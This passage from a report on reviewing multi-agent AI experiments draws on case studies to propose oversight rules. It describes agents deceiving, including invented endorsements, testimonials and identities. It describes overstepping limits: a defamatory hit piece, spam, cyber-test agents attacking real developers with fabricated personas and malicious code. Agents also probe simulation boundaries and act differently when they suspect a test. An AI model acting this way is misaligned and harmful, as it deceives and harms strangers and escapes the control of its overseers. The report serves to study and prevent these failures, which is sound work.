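One version of the experiment tested how much conventions depended on written notes. Agents could still write notes and talk to their neighbours, but could not read notes. Their communities had less collective memory and division of labour than those in any other version, yet the highest count of shared norms. Conversation was evidently enough to spread a convention. The researchers suggest that these norms were less durable without a written record. This is plausible, but a count of norms doesn't show how long they lasted.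 Also, an AI model assigned all the labels, so small differences between versions deserve little weight.

When agents could read notes, on average about 41% of a community's members read its notes, compared with 6% of outsiders. So after an operator removes a troublesome agent, the rest of its community may still follow instructions it left in notes.

Errors can persist in the same way. In the AI Village, a false claim about Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, grew as agents carried it forward in their shared memory. Kozobarich noticed that doubts were lost from the Village's memory files, which helps to explain how this happens. If several agents then repeat the claim, they can appear to have confirmed it independently. The Heifer claim was more serious than a false food warning in a simulation because it concerned a real organisation.

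### Five towns and their crimes

*Emergence World* describes a 2026 experiment in which the startup Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. All the towns had the same ten roles, such as scientist and conflict mediator, and the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. The agents needed energy to survive, could vote on new laws, and had tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

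| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

Fortune (2026) described Claude's town as a "largely stable democratic society with zero crime", but the company's paper, also called *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), warns against reading the results as a ranking of the models. The researchers say they ran each town several times with broadly consistent results, but the published figures come from one representative run of each. They also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

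Claude's town looks less admirable on other measures. Its agents cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which suggests very little real debate. They also told the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none when the town's records showed it had some. The crime figures did not include these lies because they counted only punches, thefts and arson.

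The company also reports that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. Evidence that agents pick up bad behaviour from their neighbours would be important, but the paper provides little. The two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. That agent may have learned from the others, but provocation, scarce resources or chance could also explain so few incidents. A better test would put Claude agents into several towns that differ only in whether the neighbours are peaceful or violent.

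The violations in the mixed town are also hard to blame on a whole model, because the paper attributes 216 of the 237 to two Gemini agents and only three to another. The paper's total is also well below the 352 crimes in the company's blog post. Grok agents changed more than Claude agents: their violations fell from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained them, which is possible, but the evidence is again from one run.

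They similarly suggest that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, which the blog post mentions, is that seven of the ten agents had died.

Reviewers may be most worried by how the agents treated the experiment's boundaries. Emergence AI says that some agents recognised that other simulated worlds existed and tried to interact with them in ways the company hadn't anticipated. One also posted on the town's billboards to see whether it could manipulate the humans watching.

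### The hazard list

The questions below are a proposal, but each hazard has appeared in an experiment or an actual run. The quality of the evidence varies widely.

| Hazard | Evidence | Question for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Agents given the same input all make the same choice | 24 groups in each condition, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* | What happens if every agent does the same thing at once? |
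| Unsafe instructions spread | Individual cases in Shapira and colleagues | Who can edit the documents that agents treat as instructions? |
| Agreement passes for verification | One case in Shapira and colleagues | What does the checking agent know that the first agent didn't? |
| Tasks run without an end condition | Individual cases in Shapira and colleagues | What ends each scheduled or background task? |
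| Nobody can trace responsibility | Individual cases in Shapira and colleagues | Do the logs connect each outward action to the messages behind it? |
| No agent checks the combined result | About 30 runs per setup in Srinivasan and colleagues | Which agent is in charge of safety, and can it change the others' work? |
| Agents act before reading messages, or undo others' work | Usually 20 runs per scenario and setup in Paliskara and colleagues | Which actions does the software block until the agent is up to date? |
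| False claims and orders outlast their authors | Five runs per version in *TerraLingua*, and the Heifer case | Who can correct or delete a shared record? |
| Agents behave differently among other models | One published run per town in Akkil and colleagues | Has the operator tried the same mixture in a closed run? |

Weak evidence of a hazard can still justify an easy precaution. For example, logging which message led to an email takes little work and can be worthwhile even if nobody knows how often agents spread a false accusation. Strong evidence matters more when a precaution is difficult or when the operator wants to publish a claim about how agents behave.

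### Why ten agents are not ten observations

Suppose a researcher watches ten agents in one town and finds that six of them lie. One agent may have started a rumour that the other five repeated, so the researcher can't treat the ten as independent samples. Because the agents share a history, each additional agent provides less new information than the one before.

Statisticians describe this with the *intraclass correlation*, written ρ. It is 0 when members of a group are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 when they are identical. For a group of *n* agents, the effective sample size is:

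*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Zheng and colleagues ran a budget experiment with eight copies of one model and estimated the correlation ρ for the personality questionnaire at between −0.079 and 0.129. At the upper end, the eight agents were worth about 4.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, a town of ten would be worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.129), or about 4.6, and a town of a hundred only about 7.3. The limit for a town of any size is 1 / 0.129, or about 7.8. Because each new town adds an independent observation, running more towns soon helps more than adding agents to one.

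These figures are a rough guide, because the correlation depends on what the researchers measure. Some estimates were close to zero or slightly negative, so treating the agents as independent would have caused little error in those cases. Theft and panic could well spread more easily among agents than questionnaire answers do. If ρ were 0.5, ten agents would provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A researcher with a single town can't estimate ρ, because that requires comparing differences within towns with differences between them.

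For questions about the town as a whole, such as whether it survives, each town counts as one observation, no matter how many agents live there. The published results from Akkil and colleagues therefore provide one observation of survival for each model.

A *permutation test* shows how little can be concluded from so few towns. It measures how often randomly shuffling the towns' labels would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With one town for each of two models, there are only two ways to assign the labels, and both give an equally large difference. With three towns each, there are 20 ways, so even a perfect separation between the models would occur by chance 10% of the time, as Zheng and colleagues point out. With four towns each, there are 70 ways, and the figure drops to 2.9%. This test therefore needs at least four runs per condition to meet the usual 5% standard,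 and more if the difference is less clear-cut.

Repeating an experiment is expensive. Paliskara and colleagues report that a team of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the chunks of text that models process, in one pass through 74 of their scenarios. Operators with a fixed budget should usually run several small populations rather than one large one. Each repetition of an open run could also bother a new set of strangers, so operators should do as much of the repetition as possible in closed runs.

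Agents can change even when they are alone, and more runs don't solve that problem. Zheng and colleagues had some copies of the model write alone for as long as others spent talking. The copies that talked changed their questionnaire answers by about 0.92 points more than copies that did neither, summed over five personality traits. The copies that wrote alone changed by about 0.7 points more than the inactive copies, or about three quarters as much. The difference between talking and writing alone wasn't statistically significant. A researcher who had compared only the talking and inactive copies could easily have attributed the whole effect to conversation.

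### When agents can guess what the experiment is about

Human volunteers who guess the purpose of a study may behave as they think the researchers want. Models can do something similar, and their training data includes accounts of many famous experiments. In the audit that Huxiu cites, the model guessed the study's purpose correctly about two-thirds of the time. If a model recognises a classic conformity experiment, its agents may reproduce the textbook result without influencing one another.

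Agents sometimes say that they suspect a test. When the researcher tested the agents by pretending to be their owner, Doug replied that it would not fall for social engineering if this was a test. Suspicion may make agents more careful than they would be in ordinary use. But it could also make them behave worse, since a model that finds itself in a town with an arson tool may conclude that it is in a story where it is expected to start a fire.

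A correct guess doesn't prove the result is wrong. The audit's figure shows how often models could identify a study's purpose, not how often this changed their behaviour. The operator can check both fairly easily. Before the run, they can show the agents' instructions to a fresh copy of the model and ask what the experiment is about. If it guesses correctly, they can disguise the setup and see whether the agents still behave the same way.

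The people or models that label the results can also create false findings. Akkil and colleagues used a model to search for deception, then checked the cases it flagged against the towns' records. The records confirmed only 17 of the 44 cases from the mixed and Gemini towns, and some of the supposed lies were accurate reports of real crimes. Paliskara and colleagues report that their Claude teams made up claims about people in more than half of the food and travel runs, but they used a Claude model to identify these claims and did not compare its labels with human ones.

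### What to ask about scientific value

If a run's design can't answer the operator's question, the run has very little benefit to weigh against its harms, even if the only harm is a few wasted hours for strangers. Some questions don't need a large controlled experiment. Shapira and colleagues needed only one example to show that an agent could spread a harmful instruction, so a small, improvised study was enough. It would have been a poor way to find out which model was safer.

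The reviewer should therefore start with the claim the operator hopes to make, then ask:

1. How many independent runs will there be in each condition, and is that enough for the claim?
2. What will the operator compare the population with? A claim about social influence needs agents that do the same amount of work alone.
3. Which parts of the expected result did the operator supply through roles, tools or instructions?
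4. Can the model guess the purpose, and does disguising it change the result?
5. Who will label the agents' behaviour, and what records can confirm the labels?
6. Will the operator publish every run, including the dull ones, or choose a representative?
7. Could a closed run answer the same question?

Operators who only want to see what happens may not have a claim to test yet. A reviewer can reasonably let them explore in a closed run, where weak evidence does not harm outsiders, and ask them to state a specific question before the agents contact anyone outside the run.

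## Who needs protection: bystanders, participants and perhaps the agents

People outside an experiment rarely know it exists until they get a message from it, and usually no ethics board protects their interests. The AI Village's emails and an anonymous operator's coding agent show what can happen to these bystanders. A month-long experiment in California shows what changes when people agree first.

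### The AI Village emails

In autumn 2025 the AI Village's staff asked their agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and the Claude agents tried to promote it to charities. For another goal, they made a daily word puzzle and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's Tekofsky counts about 300 attempted emails in two weeks, most of which contained errors or made-up information. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

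The false claim about Heifer International began with the charity's refusal of the tool. Heifer was the only charity that answered, and it declined in separate replies to two agents. The agent running Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". In later emails, agents wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, had tested its loading speed and had adopted it. Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, but later wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. Its memory file held both the rejection and the supposed endorsement. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. That matters for understanding the models, but the false claim could still have harmed Heifer or a charity that trusted the endorsement.

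No misleading reply prompted the false claims in the puzzle emails. Most of the agents wrote about five to ten accurate emails, then began to invent testimonials, user numbers and teachers who used the puzzle in class. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only truthful emails, but it wrote just seven, and the other agents might have looked nearly as honest if they had stopped there. A reviewer who checked only the first few emails of the run would probably have approved the rest.

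On 22 December, Binksmith gave ten agents the goal of performing as many acts of kindness as possible by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), which includes a summary written by a model, reports that the agents mostly sent thank-you emails and carefully verified that each one had left the outbox. They had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day, but the only clearly positive reply the summary mentions came from a chair-caning business. One agent told a teaching charity that no reply was needed, although the act could not count without one.

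Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the Village's public logs to trace how one of these emails reached Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code contribution, which makes GitHub show the author's email address. The agent took four sessions to address, write and send the message, then started choosing the next programmer to email. Pike posted the email online with a furious response. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, answered "Stop", and the programmer Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole village that spam was not a kindness.

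Simon Willison, a software developer, objected that the operator let agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review. He argued that taking up a stranger's time should remain a human decision. He thought AI Digest had missed this point when it wrote about the false claims in the earlier emails, since agents were obviously going to make mistakes.

Binksmith replied that the project studies how well agents do real work, such as running a shop or organising an event, which requires them to interact with the world. He expected the emails to have wasted very little time. But he conceded that staff should probably have changed the rules after the charity emails, and that people had reacted more negatively than staff had predicted.

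He is probably right about the time. If all 157 acts were emails and each took two minutes to read, they would have taken up a little over five hours of strangers' time. But time is a poor measure of this harm, because Pike was angry that a machine had thanked him at all. Under Willison's remedy, a member of staff might well have approved the email to Pike, since it was polite and clearly labelled. Human reviewers also need a standard to apply. The Village's later standard, that a message must offer the recipient substantial value, would probably have stopped this email.

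The rules took several attempts. On 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't written to them first. The agents began preparing contributions to other people's software instead, and 37 minutes later he ruled out GitHub comments and code contributions as well. In March 2026 the staff asked the agents to meet AI agents outside the Village. The model-written summary in AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) describes them opening more than 20 "outreach issues" on other projects within half an hour, though some of the issues the agents reported later turned out not to exist. The goal was to reach agents, but people often read a project's issue page too. The approval rule Binksmith later described still exempts messages to outside AIs, which seems too permissive unless the operator knows that no person has to deal with those messages.

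### The MJ Rathbun attack

Pike could see which project had emailed him, but Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library Matplotlib, had no such information about the agent he dealt with. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered the library a small speed improvement. Shambaugh turned it down because Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and because he had prepared that task for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, accused him of "gatekeeping" and of deciding that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

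The damage spread beyond the agent's blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually when the commenters had followed a link straight to its post. This is one person's impression of a large argument, but it suggests that the attack was persuasive. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that attributed to Shambaugh quotations he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

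The operator came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no provider could see everything the agent did. Neither precaution protected the people the agent dealt with, and switching models made it harder for a provider to notice a problem.

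The operator supervised the agent very lightly. The agent scheduled its own checks of GitHub and kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work without receiving messages. The operator's replies were typically five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is probably missing.) After the complaints began, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

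The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reprints the instruction file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, stand its ground when right and champion free speech. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole or leaking private material, and ended with "Everything else is fair game." The file contained none of the usual tricks for disabling a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing its ground and free speech had appeared.

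An agent that contributes to other people's projects will regularly be turned down, and these instructions gave it several reasons to argue and almost none to walk away. A file like this can still look harmless because most of it concerns tone. Before launch, a reviewer should ask what the agents will do when somebody turns them down.

Shambaugh later gave his own odds on how the attack came about:

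| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published it without the operator's direction or approval | 75% |
| The operator ordered it, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or prompted it by hand in a chat | 5% |

Shambaugh's main evidence that the agent acted autonomously is that the code contribution, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the agent researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could. The operator's writing also looked quite different from the agent's. But nobody could verify the operator's account, and the only logs were the public record on GitHub. Within two hours of the story going viral, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. This could have given an operator a financial motive, though Shambaugh suspects outsiders created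 it.

These are careful guesses by the person with the most reason to investigate, but a complete log from the operator would have been much better evidence. The operator is responsible under all three explanations. Under the most likely one, the operator's mistake was giving an agent a combative character and a place to publish, then telling it not to ask before responding.

### The agents' study on people

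Unlike bystanders who get spammed, recruited participants can decide whether to take part, but their agreement means little if the invitation is false. When the Village's agents designed their own experiment on human subjects in September 2025, their first plan called for 90 experimental conditions, physical rooms and timed sessions, though the agents had no bodies and no money. According to Tekofsky's *Research Robots*, staff stepped in because the plan would have promised people payment, confidentiality and ethics approval that did not exist. Staff sent three messages to stop the agents from misleading participants. Separately, an agent running GPT-5 wrote a survey that promised payment and cited an ethics review board, but never sent it.

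The confidentiality promise was false because the Village publishes its agents' work. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, another model-written summary, a staff member pointed this out, and the agents replaced the promise with a warning that anyone could read the answers. Participants received that warning because a staff member happened to be reading the agents' materials.

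The agents left out the conditions they meant to compare, and nobody noticed in time, so the 39 people who responded spent their time on a study that could not produce the intended comparison. When agents run a study on people, the operator should act as the investigator by reading the invitation, completing the questionnaire and checking that the data could answer the research question. This would take perhaps an hour, and the agents could still choose the topic and write the first draft.

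### The California community

Edge Esmeralda, the temporary Californian community with 239 agents, gave agents only to people who asked for one. The organisers supplied most of the setup, although Huxiu describes residents as bringing their own agents. According to Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, a report from one of the organisers, anyone staying for several days could claim an agent, and more technical residents could connect one they already used. Residents had to activate an agent deliberately, by confirming their identity with a code, creating a private chat bot and approving a pairing code.

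The agents then looked for people their owners might want to meet. Residents had given their agents 505 wishes, such as finding a collaborator or selling a spare bottle of milk. The software found 9,688 possible connections, and the agents negotiated over them. Most negotiations ended within two exchanges. Of the 572 suggestions that reached residents, both people accepted 147, or about 26%, and began talking. For those matches, the agents typically negotiated for about five seconds, while the median time from discovery to both people agreeing was 20 hours.

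About 94% of the possible connections therefore never took up a resident's attention. About three quarters of the suggestions did not lead to a conversation, even though these residents had come to the community partly to meet one another and had chosen to use an agent. Strangers who receive unsolicited messages will probably be less receptive.

Asking twice protected residents from unwanted introductions, but not from other problems. Agents invented details about their owners, credited them with ideas they had never expressed, and used up the community's shared model credits. Residents created 82 AI personas that distributed $10,000 of community money through ten decisions, without their owners confirming the final allocation. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. Huxiu reports that one agent on the agents' forum proposed packaging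 and selling the discussions, and that others objected. A resident who accepts help with introductions has not agreed to any of this, so the organiser should ask separately before an agent spends money, votes or publishes in someone's name.

Participants should also consent separately to research. In its announcement before the event, Edge Esmeralda (2026) promised surveys, interaction logs and an anonymised public dataset, but did not mention an ethics board. Anonymity would be hard to guarantee among people who eat together for a month. About 4% of the wishes touched on sensitive matters such as grief or identity, and the matching service offered an incognito mode for them. A resident might use an agent to find a conversation about grief but not want any record of it in a dataset, even with their name removed.

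### Opt-in and approval before contact

These cases suggest six working rules for open runs, all of which are proposals. An operator can enforce each rule with instructions, a technical limit that the agents can't change, or both.

The first rule is that agents write only to people who have asked for messages or agreed to receive them. After the Christmas complaints, the Village's agents built a prototype web form, with consent boxes, for people who wanted help. Public notices on the operator's own pages are still allowed, because readers can ignore them. A Twitter post helped recruit people for the agents' study without anyone having to open an email.

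An operator who lets agents contact only volunteers will learn much less about how they approach strangers. Volunteers can play charity staff, but they know it is an exercise and may be more patient than a real charity would be. The operator should accept that loss in most runs and use a mail system that sends only to approved addresses. Willison at first thought that disabling the agents' accounts would be better than prompting them, then realised that agents with an unrestricted browser could sign up for free email elsewhere. Agents therefore also need an instruction not to contact strangers, and the operator should not assume that restricting one mailbox prevents all outside contact.

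Some runs will still need to contact people who have not opted in, such as the owner of a venue that invites enquiries. A human reviewer should approve the first message to each of these people. A reviewer who approved only the first few messages of the run would miss the kind of drift seen in the puzzle emails. At one minute each, reading 300 drafts would take five hours over two weeks, which is manageable for a project that runs agents every weekday. Checking the facts would take longer. A reviewer who read only the draft would not know that Heifer had refused the tool, so each draft should come with the source for any claim about a third party.

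Approval also changes the experiment, because outsiders respond only to the messages a human has approved. The operator can recover much of the lost information by keeping the rejected drafts, which show what the agents would have sent. The Village enforces its approval rule only by instructing agents to follow it. A technical limit would let agents save drafts but allow only a staff account to send them.

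Willison (2026) made the same demand for human approval after an AI agent began running a café in Stockholm. The agent had sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel its own mistaken orders, and the police had to return a faulty submission for revision. Although this case involved one agent rather than a population, the suppliers and the police were bystanders in the same way. They were also less free than Pike to ignore a message, because handling orders and applications is their job.

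### Honest identification and a complaints address

Every message should state that an AI agent wrote it and name the operator. The email to Pike did most of this. It named the AI Village, linked to the project and warned that conversations with the agent were public by default. But the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The operator's name should therefore come first, and the model's name can go in the details.

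Labelled agents will probably get fewer replies, and people may test or tease them, which makes it harder to study how an agent would fare if people took it for a human. Researchers who need to hide that an AI is writing can recruit participants who agree to the possibility in advance, as in several persuasion studies. The mail software can add a fixed identification line that the agents can't remove, but the text above it can still be false. An agent running Sonnet 4.5 told the host of a gaming channel that it had followed the channel "for years", and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the Stockholm agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Instructions should forbid invented identities and histories, and the person approving messages should check for them.

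The identification line should also contain a complaints address that reaches a human. Abramov and van Rossum replied to the agent that had written to them, but Binksmith says that today's agents often don't read or act on incoming email. Shambaugh didn't know who owned MJ Rathbun, so he had to publish his side of the story and hope that the owner would come forward. Handling complaints takes staff time, and acting on them will sometimes interrupt behaviour that the operator wanted to observe. Software can put the address in every message and copy all replies to staff, but it can't make anybody answer. The operator should therefore name the person responsible and set a deadline, such as one working day, with a faster response if the agents are still contacting people.

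### Named people and published logs

Agents should not publish anything about named private people. A volunteer such as Shambaugh should count as private, even though his decisions about code are public. The agent could still have argued that its change made the software faster without discussing the character of the person who rejected it. Banning only false statements would be too narrow, because agents are poor judges of their own accuracy and an accurate post can still encourage strangers to harass someone.

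This rule prevents agents from doing some worthwhile things, such as writing local news, reviewing a book by a little-known author or publicly thanking a helpful volunteer. An operator can allow exceptions with the permission of the person being written about. An instruction alone is weak protection, since MJ Rathbun's file already included an instruction not to be an asshole. Software can hold any post that contains a personal name until someone has read it, but it will miss nicknames, account names and phrases such as "the maintainer who closed my request". If the agents regularly write about work they do with other people, it is safest to have a person approve every public post.

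The last rule is to remove personal information from logs before publishing them. The Village's replay page loaded detailed transcripts that included recipients' email addresses, which Willison removed from his own written account. The email to Pike included a notice that conversations were public, but his address was already in the record by the time he read it. The Village has since released more than a year of its data to researchers, so it is more important to remove such details carefully.

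There is a strong argument for keeping the logs open. Willison could reconstruct the incident within a day because the Village had published so much, whereas nobody outside could do the same for MJ Rathbun. Publishing less would also have hidden the agents' false claims from the people best placed to criticise them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the agents' own actions after a delay, remove outsiders' messages and contact details, and keep a complete copy for investigators. The operator would lose the live broadcast and have to pay someone to check the records, because software can reliably mask email addresses but a person needs to look for names, health problems and combinations of details that identify someone. Telling the agents not to record private information may help a little, though they need some of it to do their work.

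### Whether the agents could be wronged

It is much less certain that a run can harm the agents themselves. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise morally significant in the near future. The precautionary argument is that easy steps to avoid suffering are justified even without proof that it occurs. This argument is somewhat stronger for large populations, because any harm could affect thousands of agents at once.

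*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, 2025) proposes five principles for organisations. Research should aim to prevent suffering and to understand the risks and benefits of conscious AI. Organisations should try to develop conscious AI only if this serves those aims and they have effective safeguards. They should proceed in stages, share what they learn unless it would help irresponsible people, and avoid overconfident claims about consciousness.

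In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that current systems showed no evidence of consciousness and that work on AI welfare was premature and dangerous. He worried that systems which merely seem conscious would lead people to form unhealthy attachments, encourage delusions and draw society into a fight over AI rights. He thought developers should avoid building such systems. His warning is a serious one for operators who broadcast their agents' emotional outbursts to an audience, but it is a weaker objection to precautions that make no claim about what agents feel.

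A cautious reviewer could ask for a few such precautions:

1. If the design includes starvation, threats or prolonged abuse, the operator explains why the question needs them.
2. Agents have a tool for leaving an abusive conversation, and staff look at how often they use it.
3. The operator keeps the agents' memory files after the run instead of deleting them.
4. Publications describe what the agents wrote and did, without presenting a plea or complaint as proof of feeling.

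Most of this would take an hour or two to arrange. None of it should give agents a veto over shutdown, because the people a run is harming have a far more certain claim to protection. An operator who keeps the memory files can end a run immediately and still restart the agents later, which makes shutdown easier to accept.

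## Limiting access and testing the setup before launch

Most of the rules that protect bystanders depend on software, such as a mail system that refuses unapproved addresses or a counter that stops at 200 messages. An operator can test that software before launch. The technical review has six steps. The operator lists every way the agents can reach the outside, justifies each one, restricts it, tests the restriction, rehearses the run in a closed copy of the setup, and then widens access in stages. Security teams already practise most of these steps, but the full sequence is this report's proposal. A July 2026 incident at a government laboratory showed what can happen when an operator misses several of them, even one with far more security expertise than any hobbyist.

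### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures what attackers could do with new models. To compare two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data, it ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs acted against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

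In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute had deliberately given these agents open internet access, so none of them had to break out of containment. The developers' filters against hacking were also switched off. Both choices were common practice for measuring the most a model can do. Under the tiers proposed earlier, open internet access alone would have put the run in tier 4, which requires a live monitor.

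The institute's main error was relying on an old judgement that internet access was an acceptable risk. It had made that judgement with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit it quickly enough as models improved. The mistake was easy to make because the setup itself had not changed, but the choice of model mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took the unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of 35 (3%). An approval should therefore name the models it covers and lapse when the operator adds another.

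In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. An agent that believes this must either give up or break the rules, and these agents were persistent. Correcting the prompt would not have prevented all the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Still, checking that a task is solvable before launch is much easier than investigating an attack on strangers afterward.

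Social experiments can have the same fault. For example, the AI Village's agents had to find a venue without any money. A reviewer should ask whether the agents can reach their goal honestly with the resources they have.

No one had told the agents what they must not do online, either. The institute says it had not been clear before then that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. A follow-up experiment by its staff gives some idea of how much an instruction would have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before the worst attack, edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, and let it continue in a simulation. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section telling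 it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

A plain prohibition stopped most of the attacks, and the institute could have written one in a sentence or two. But a 12% failure rate is far too high for an instruction to be the only barrier. The prohibition was in a summary, and a model might give it more weight in the original prompt.

The institute had no monitor built for the evaluation. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July and went unnoticed for about three days, until general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of that alert.

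The institute was testing agents separately, but one of them left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. When reviewing an experiment with a population of agents, a reviewer should therefore treat any site that two agents can both write to as a connection between them, even if the agents are supposed to be independent.

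The institute promised three changes: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations, including checks that tasks are solvable. It paused its riskiest cyber tests in the meantime. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most testing. The institute was also auditing past evaluations, whose transcripts contained close to four million messages according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

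The institute and Anthropic, which developed the model responsible for most of the trouble, both investigated afterwards and discussed their findings with each other. The institute is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for review. That review will be most useful if it covers the decision to allow internet access as well as the model's behaviour, because the decision is what other operators can copy or avoid.

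### Listing and justifying each channel

A *channel* here is anything through which an agent can affect something outside the operator's environment. Channels include email, forum posts, web forms, code repositories, file-sharing services, calendar invitations, payment systems, and shared files and caches. Search boxes also count, since a search sends text to somebody else's computer.

Operators tend to list the channels they meant to provide, so a reviewer should start from the agents' passwords, installed tools and network rules and work out what those would permit. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends this kind of threat modelling, or working through how an agent could misuse each tool, permission or connection. For a small run, two people could probably do it in an afternoon.

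For each channel, the operator then writes down what the run would lose without it. A reason such as "the agents may need the internet" is too vague. The institute gave its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, but an operator who needs access only for that could install the tools beforehand. The institute now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. An operator who can't name a finding that depends on a channel should close that channel.

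### Restricting what remains

In October 2026 three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary guidance on controlling highly capable agents during training and evaluation. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. The agencies' *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends giving agents only the access their tasks require. Where possible, the operator should keep an *allowlist* of outside addresses the agents may contact and block everything else. Any remaining traffic should pass through a monitored *gateway*, a single point where software can inspect or stop it.

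Even a short allowlist can give agents broad access. A single entry for a large code-hosting site, for example, would let them reach millions of strangers, so the gateway also has to distinguish reading a page from submitting something to it. That can be difficult with modern websites. An operator who can't do it reliably should give agents saved copies of the pages instead.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to keep the keys to the model's own service outside the agents' environment. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

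Instructions are still worth wording carefully. Anthropic advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first sentence still applies if someone misconfigures the network and the agent can get online. The second would then be false, which would give the agent a reason to think that the websites it can see are part of a simulation.

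### Confirming the restrictions by test

Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, although their prompts said they had no internet access. Anthropic later found a seventh such run among transcripts that its first search had missed.

If the plan is correct but the setup doesn't match it, reviewers can't find the fault by reading the plan. Someone has to test the setup from inside the agents' environment. The simplest test is to run a script there that tries to contact an outside server the operator owns. The tester should then try to break each limit by sending one message too many, using an expired password, writing to an address that isn't on the approved list, and registering a new account.

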